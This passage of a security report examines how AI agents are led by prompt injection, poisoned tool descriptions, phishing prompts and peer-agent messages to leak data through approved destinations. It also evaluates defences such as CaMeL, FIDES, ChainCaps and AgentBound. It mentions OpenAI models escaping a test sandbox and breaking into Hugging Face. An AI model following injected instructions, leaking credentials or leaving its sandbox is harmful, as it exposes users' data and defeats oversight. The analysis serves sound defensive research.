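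The staged phishing test of February 2026 began with an email that looked like a routine request from a colleague and contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate applies to that one well-made attack, not to phishing in general.

In the same account, Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. That benchmark measures resistance to untrusted text, while the instructions in the phishing test came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. This explains the gap between the results, though the tests are too different to compare directly. The leak in the phishing test, unlike the Cowork leak, went to an outside address that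 a simple allowlist would probably have blocked.

Anthropic advises developers to be wary of custom components because the proxy it wrote itself failed, while the established isolation software it used held. Custom components have faced far fewer attacks than standard ones.

The Cowork leak only weakly supports that advice, because a standard proxy with the same rule would have approved the same upload. Cowork's proxy had no bug in the usual sense, and Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly".

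Other flaws support the advice better. Anthropic's sandbox runtime did not properly enforce its network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. A user who meant to block everything could therefore have left some connections open. Anthropic has patched this flaw. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

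Standard isolation can also fail. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a Linux kernel flaw that affected Vercel's live sandboxes. Anthropic's finding, which covers its own products up to May 2026, is a reason to prefer well-tested isolation software, but such software still needs updates and can't correct an overly permissive network policy.

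### How much the disclosures prove

These cases are strong evidence that data can leak through approved destinations. Anthropic, Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response, which they would have had little reason to do if the attacks had not worked. The evidence for the Vercel flaw depends more on the finders' own account, since Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figures but adds no independent measurements.

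Like the demonstrations by Invariant Labs and AppOmni, these disclosures can't show how common such leaks are. Nobody counts the attempts that a model ignored or a proxy refused. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for ForcedLeak, and SC Media reports 9.3 for EchoLeak. These scores measure how much damage an attack could do and how easily, but not how often anyone has tried it.

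The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that these particular attacks were rare or absent, because a leak through an approved destination leaves few traces. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has made an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Its servers also can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so searching old uploads for stolen files would be hard. Microsoft may have been better able to look for EchoLeak, because the data passed through its own Teams service.

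Not every real incident with AI agents is relevant here. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) recounts how OpenAI models left a test sandbox through permitted network access in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but prompt injection was not the cause.

### Whether tool descriptions and peer agents would use the same exits

None of the four demonstrations used a tool description or a message from a peer agent. Rehberger and PromptArmor both state that the injected text could equally have come from an MCP server, but neither tested this. There is still a good reason to think they are right, which becomes clearer if the chance of a leak is split in two:

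Chance of a leak = chance that the agent makes the request × chance that the control lets that request through

The entry point affects the first part. In MCPTox, the same instructions worked much less well in tool descriptions than other attacks did, so a success rate for files can't be applied to descriptions. The second part depends only on what the control checks. Cowork's original proxy checked the hostname, so it would have approved the upload whether a file, a tool description or a sub-agent's report had prompted it. The repaired proxy would refuse an attacker's key wherever the agent had found it.

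Suppose a poisoned file makes an agent attempt the upload in 2% of tasks, and a poisoned description does so in 10%. The leak rates would also be 2% and 10% with the original proxy, but both would fall to zero for this route with the repaired one. A better exit control helps against entry points its designers never considered, as long as the agent makes the same request through the same control.

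That condition can fail when the attacker supplies the tool. The stranger who runs the purchasing manager's currency server doesn't need an account at an approved storage service, because the assistant already sends the server data in its requests. Cowork's fix would not apply, since it checks only traffic to Anthropic's API. The company has to either limit which data the assistant may put in a currency request or not connect the server to an assistant that can read contracts.

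A tool server on the user's computer may have its own route to the network, as Cowork's local servers do. Anthropic still considers local tools easier to audit than remote ones, because a user can read the code and pin the version. It advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

A flaw in Docker's sandboxes for coding agents could have let an attacker use a protective feature to steal developers' API keys. Developers can add third-party kits to these sandboxes and approve the domains to which Docker may send their keys. Docker adds the keys to requests itself. But it did not check the destinations again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). A malicious update to a kit could therefore redirect requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would send the key there without asking. This did not require prompt injection,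 because the attacker controlled the kit. The logs did not show that Docker had added a key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November.

Whether an image can leak data depends on where the agent's output goes. ForcedLeak and EchoLeak worked because an application displayed the output and loaded the images in it. A poisoned tool description could exploit the same behaviour if the agent's answer appeared in such an application. If only another agent reads a sub-agent's report, no image would load, though the image's address might be copied into the answer the user sees.

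With peer agents, it also matters which agent has the data and which has network access. Suppose the purchasing assistant's sub-agent, which doesn't have the contract, reads a poisoned news page. To leak the contract, it would have to get the assistant either to upload it, subject to the assistant's network policy, or to send the contents to the sub-agent, whose own policy would then apply. If a company restricts the assistant but gives the sub-agent open web access, the contract can still leak through the sub-agent.

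The phishing test also suggests why boundary laundering could be effective. When an orchestrator copies injected text into a sub-agent's task, the text arrives in the same position as the prompt the Anthropic employee pasted. Models that resist instructions in web pages may be much more willing to follow them in that position. The network control would treat the resulting request the same in either case.

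If the peer agent belongs to another company, data can leak without an upload. Suppose the purchasing assistant is negotiating with a supplier's agent, which asks what terms a competing supplier has offered. If the assistant replied with those terms, it would leak them to an approved destination, since the two agents have to communicate to do their work. A proxy could confirm that the message went to the right company, but not that the company was entitled to the information in it.

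## Designs that control which data may reach which tool

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, then checks the labels before the data reaches a tool. A system needs this information to decide, for example, whether a competitor's prices may go into a message to a supplier.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" proposal and divides an agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's latest message and email the summary to the finance director.

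1. The planning model reads the request but not the message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the message, has it summarised and emails the summary to the director.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To summarise the message, the interpreter passes it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
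4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

Text hidden in the message might make the summary false, but it can't add a second email to the program. If the program contains branches, untrusted data can influence which one runs but can't create a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the data that goes into a planned call, such as an address the quarantined model extracts from the message, so the design relies on the policies for that.

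The security claim is that an injection can't cause a call the policies forbid, provided that the labels and policies are correct and the planning model reads only trusted text. The system doesn't have to recognise the attack, which helps against adaptive attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) repeatedly rewrites injections to get past the defence in place. The most robust defences in its tests were CaMeL and ROPE, which both restrict where a tool's arguments may come from.

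In the June 2025 revision of its paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version, from March 2025, reported 67%, a figure that Tallam and Miller (2025) repeat in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because the model has to write a program, which is longer than an ordinary tool call.

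CaMeLoT, one of several 2026 designs that extend the approach, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It uses a model checker, which is software that searches every possible path through the program for a violation. For example, a security team could require the agent to get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, whereas CaMeLoT would detect it beforehand and send the faulty path back to the planning model for repair. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe programs.

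*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that store results and reuse them in later requests.

### One email and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, so the planning model can choose its next step after each result. FIDES hides a result in a variable only when the result's label is more restrictive than the label of the text the planner has already read. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. If it opens untrusted text, FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted.

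Each label has two parts, origin and permitted readers. When a value draws on several others, FIDES combines their labels:

Origin = untrusted if any input is untrusted

Readers = only the people who may read every input

Now suppose the manager asks the assistant to email the contract to the supplier's lawyer, whose address is in the supplier's latest message. An attacker has sent a message that looks like the supplier's but gives the attacker's address.

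| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Trusted | Manager, supplier's lawyer |
| Message | Untrusted | Manager, sender |
| Address taken from the message | Untrusted | Manager, sender |
| Contract with a passage from the message added | Untrusted | Manager |

The planner decides to send the email without reading the message, so the decision is trusted, but the recipient's address is in a variable labelled untrusted. FIDES can apply two rules before the call. The trusted-action rule requires that the decision, and any argument the policy names, come from trusted sources. The permitted-flow rule requires that every recipient be permitted to read the content.

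| Recipient's address | Trusted-action rule | Permitted-flow rule |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's, from the message | Fails | Fails |
| The lawyer's real address, from a genuine message | Fails | Passes |
| A new adviser's, typed by the manager | Passes | Fails |

The attacker's address fails both rules, so FIDES blocks the call. An egress proxy, even one that required the company's own credential, would have allowed all three emails because they go to the approved mail server from the right account.

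The other two rows show why the choice of rules matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if either rule allows it. This permits both legitimate emails, on the assumption that a manager who types a new address means to share the contract. Requiring both rules to allow it is safer but would block both emails.

The result also depends on which arguments the policy checks. The policies that Costa and colleagues used on AgentDojo did not check tool arguments. If a policy required only that the decision to send be trusted, the contract would go to the attacker.

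### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues checked these by hand and rejected them. Hiding text in variables therefore prevented most of the attacks, but stopping all of them required the policies.

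The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company wouldn't know the attacks in advance, so it would have to guess which fields an attacker might control. An attack through a field it wrongly trusted could get past the rules.

The policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. On a simple average across the benchmark's four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84.3% of tasks without the policies and 41.9% with them. FIDES completed 50.0% with them. Costa and colleagues highlight a much smaller loss of 6.3%, but that figure is for a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks turned off.

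### Limits on tool servers

Labels don't stop a tool server from opening files or network connections itself, and many MCP servers run with all of the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each server in a container with its own permissions. The server comes with a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, in a vocabulary modelled on Android's app permissions. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders or web addresses, and the container blocks the rest.

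AgentBound could let the currency server contact its source of exchange rates while denying it access to the manager's files. In tests on malicious servers, it blocked attacks that needed forbidden files or unlisted addresses, including some that began with a poisoned description. It did not block an attack in which a time server's description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server, because only the recipient changed and the transfer still went through a permitted endpoint. The stranger's description could likewise redirect an email that the company's document server is allowed to send.

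A language model can draft the manifests. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers, most of whom didn't reply. The researchers report that 80.9% were correct; judging by the published percentages, that is 17 of 21 drafts. In a larger, more convincing check, drafts for 48 servers agreed with manifests written by two of the researchers on 787 of 816 capabilities (96.4%).

### Permissions that can only shrink

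An agent can follow the rules for every tool and still leak data by combining the tools. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, looks up public pay data, summarises both and emails the summary outside the company. Each call is permitted on its own. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) identifies the same weakness in per-call permissions, which can't detect private content in an ordinary argument sent to an authorised destination.

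ChainCaps gives every value a budget, the set of places it may still go. When a tool produces a new value, a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers calculates the new budget:

Budget of the output = the tool's own limit ∩ the budgets of all the inputs

The symbol ∩ means that only destinations found in every set remain. If salaries may only appear on the user's screen, a summary that includes them may only appear there too, however many tools the data passes through. The proxy can't detect which words in the model's context influenced its next call, so it also applies the restrictions on everything the model has read. A signed, single-use token can authorise an exception.

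Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25.2% and 67.8%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%. The models still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. On a harder set of legitimate tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when it reset the context's restrictions between tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts or shell commands, whose effects the proxy can't fully observe.

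ChainCaps also assumes that manifests are accurate. A malicious server could undermine the policy by declaring too generous a limit for its tool, so a company shouldn't let the stranger write the currency server's manifest.

### A simpler rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no labels. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

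- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta and a similar rule for the Chromium browser. The purchasing assistant has all three properties. The company could let it read only trusted sources, block its access to the contract folder, or have a person approve what it sends. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could research suppliers on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the contract.

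Developers can apply this rule without deciding who may read each document, but it is much coarser than FIDES. The rule would require supervision for an email to the supplier's lawyer as well as one to an attacker. Developers also have to recognise every untrustworthy input. An agent that reads a stranger's tool description has the first property even if it has no web or email access. Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user approves a warning without reading it.

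### When the planner reads a poisoned description

CaMeL keeps web pages and messages away from the planning model, but the planner still has to read the tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues object in MindGuard that a poisoned description therefore attacks the part of the system that CaMeL assumes is trusted. The formal definitions support this objection. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, and Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity as following a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A system that follows a poisoned plan could therefore satisfy that definition.

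Suppose the currency server's description contains an instruction to email the contract to the stranger, and the planner writes the stranger's address directly into its program. CaMeLoT labels the planner's text as trusted, and FIDES would also treat the planner's decision as trusted. The address would therefore pass the trusted-action rule, although it would fail if it came from a supplier's message.

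The permitted-flow rule would still block the email. The stranger isn't a permitted reader of the contract, and the interpreter checks this without consulting the model. A system that requires the email to pass both rules would refuse it, but one that accepts either rule would send it. ChainCaps would also block the email if the contract's budget excluded the stranger's address. Safin and colleagues' policy check still worked when the reviewer was compromised, for the same reason.

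Enforcement outside the model can therefore protect secrets from a poisoned planner, if the policy doesn't treat the plan itself as permission. It gives less protection against harm that doesn't expose data to a forbidden reader. For example, a poisoned plan could delete the contract if the policy relied on the trusted-action rule to prevent deletion.

The AgentDojo results don't settle how well this works in practice, because the benchmark's attacks come from data such as emails, files and web pages, not from tool descriptions.

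One fix is to label the stranger's description as untrusted. FIDES's formal model allows this, since the tool list's label carries over to everything the model produces. But the planner reads the list before its first decision, so every later action would also be untrusted, and each consequential one would need approval. A company could instead write its own description of the converter and show the planner only that. Wang and colleagues propose MindGuard, which looks for signs that a description influenced a call, as a complement to CaMeL.

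The planner also trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller point out that someone could trick a user into submitting a malicious prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing test, and they suggest screening users' requests. Screening might miss a prompt that looks routine, but a rule about who may receive credentials would still apply.

### When a peer agent's output has no label

A label protects data only while it stays attached to the data. In the boundary-laundering attack, the orchestrator lost the label when it copied the database agent's report into another agent's task.

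Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this weakness affects any team of two or more agents that pass each other tasks in plain text, can use any of their tools when instructed to, and have at least one tool among them that returns untrusted data. Such a team lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it individually.

Running each agent under CaMeL still helps against attacks that must redirect an agent that reads the injected text as data. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, text in a public table led a database agent to open a private one. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with each agent running under CaMeL, it failed in all five trials.

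Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which may contain only trusted text, and another for untrusted values and their labels. The receiving planner can use those values as variables but can't read them. This stopped the remaining attacks in their benchmark. The researchers used no data policies in those tests, so they tested whether plans could be hijacked, not whether secrecy labels stay attached to data passed between agents.

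If a report arrives without labels, the safest default is to treat it as untrusted and withhold it from anyone outside the company. The purchasing assistant could still show the sub-agent's news report to the manager, but could not use it to decide what to buy. Treating the report as trusted would again let an attacker influence purchases through it. An outside company's agent is harder to handle because it could attach false labels and sign them.

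Permissions can also shrink as agents delegate work. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), an agent that passes on a task can remove permissions and add conditions, but can't grant more than it received. The paper cites a system, cA2A, that checked this on 5,400 generated delegation chains and linked the origin records from one agent to the next. Such a check would stop the news sub-agent from gaining access to email, but an agent that needs email for its task could still misuse it.

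### Who writes the policies

The strongest practical objection is that people must write and update the rules. Jiang and colleagues measured how much this matters by running ChainCaps with manifests of different quality.

| Manifest | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

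Poor manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. The good result with a checklist suggests organisations may not need an expert for every tool. ChainCaps also includes a program that checks for common mistakes, such as permissions that cover every destination.

CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend shared modules written in a policy language. Documents also need accurate labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

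In the purchasing task, a strict policy can block a routine step. A price taken from the contract can be shared only with those allowed to read the contract, and the stranger running the currency server isn't one of them. If the company requires the permitted-flow rule, the assistant can't convert the price until someone approves an exception. An exception for single numbers would make the converter usable, but an exception for free text would allow the whole contract to be sent to the server.

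### When untrusted text has to guide the work

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete whatever is due today on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

FIDES can let a small amount of untrusted information through. To find out whether an email contains a meeting request, the planner has the quarantined model answer only yes or no. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but can't fit new instructions into it. The quarantined model then puts the meeting's details into a fixed form, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. This works when the developer can anticipate the possible actions, but not when the email contains an open-ended list of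 tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons were unfair to these designs. Protected agents had to finish tasks without help, while the results for unprotected agents assumed, in effect, that a person would approve every risky action. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but takes the policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

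Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. Fewer requests may make people read each one more carefully, but a mistake does more harm, because an injection in an endorsed email would count as trusted from then on. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them, so they didn't measure how often people would endorse a malicious email.

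### Leaks that labels miss

Labels follow data from one value to another, but an agent's choices can also reveal information. If an assistant contacts one supplier when its budget is above a certain amount and another when it is below, an observer can learn something about the budget without seeing the figure. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless request as many times as a secret number, so anyone who can see the access log can work out the number. Errors and delays can also reveal information. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops, combining repeated requests and making operations take a constant time.

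These are modern versions of Lampson's covert channels. They usually carry much less data than an email attachment, but a few bits may be enough to reveal whether a company will accept an offer.

These designs can also miss attacks that work through the agent's answer to the user. FIDES's standard setup treats answers as harmless and checks only tool calls. In EchoLeak, however, the data leaked when an application loaded an image in Copilot's answer. Costa and colleagues note that developers can apply policies to answers too, and an application that loads external images would need such policies. Tallam and Miller add that a summary might repeat a hidden instruction to a person, who could then carry it out.

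FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the sequence or timing of calls. A stronger guarantee would also cover what the agent's choices reveal, but they consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read something secret. Under that rule, an assistant could open a confidential contract but could not then look up the supplier on the web.
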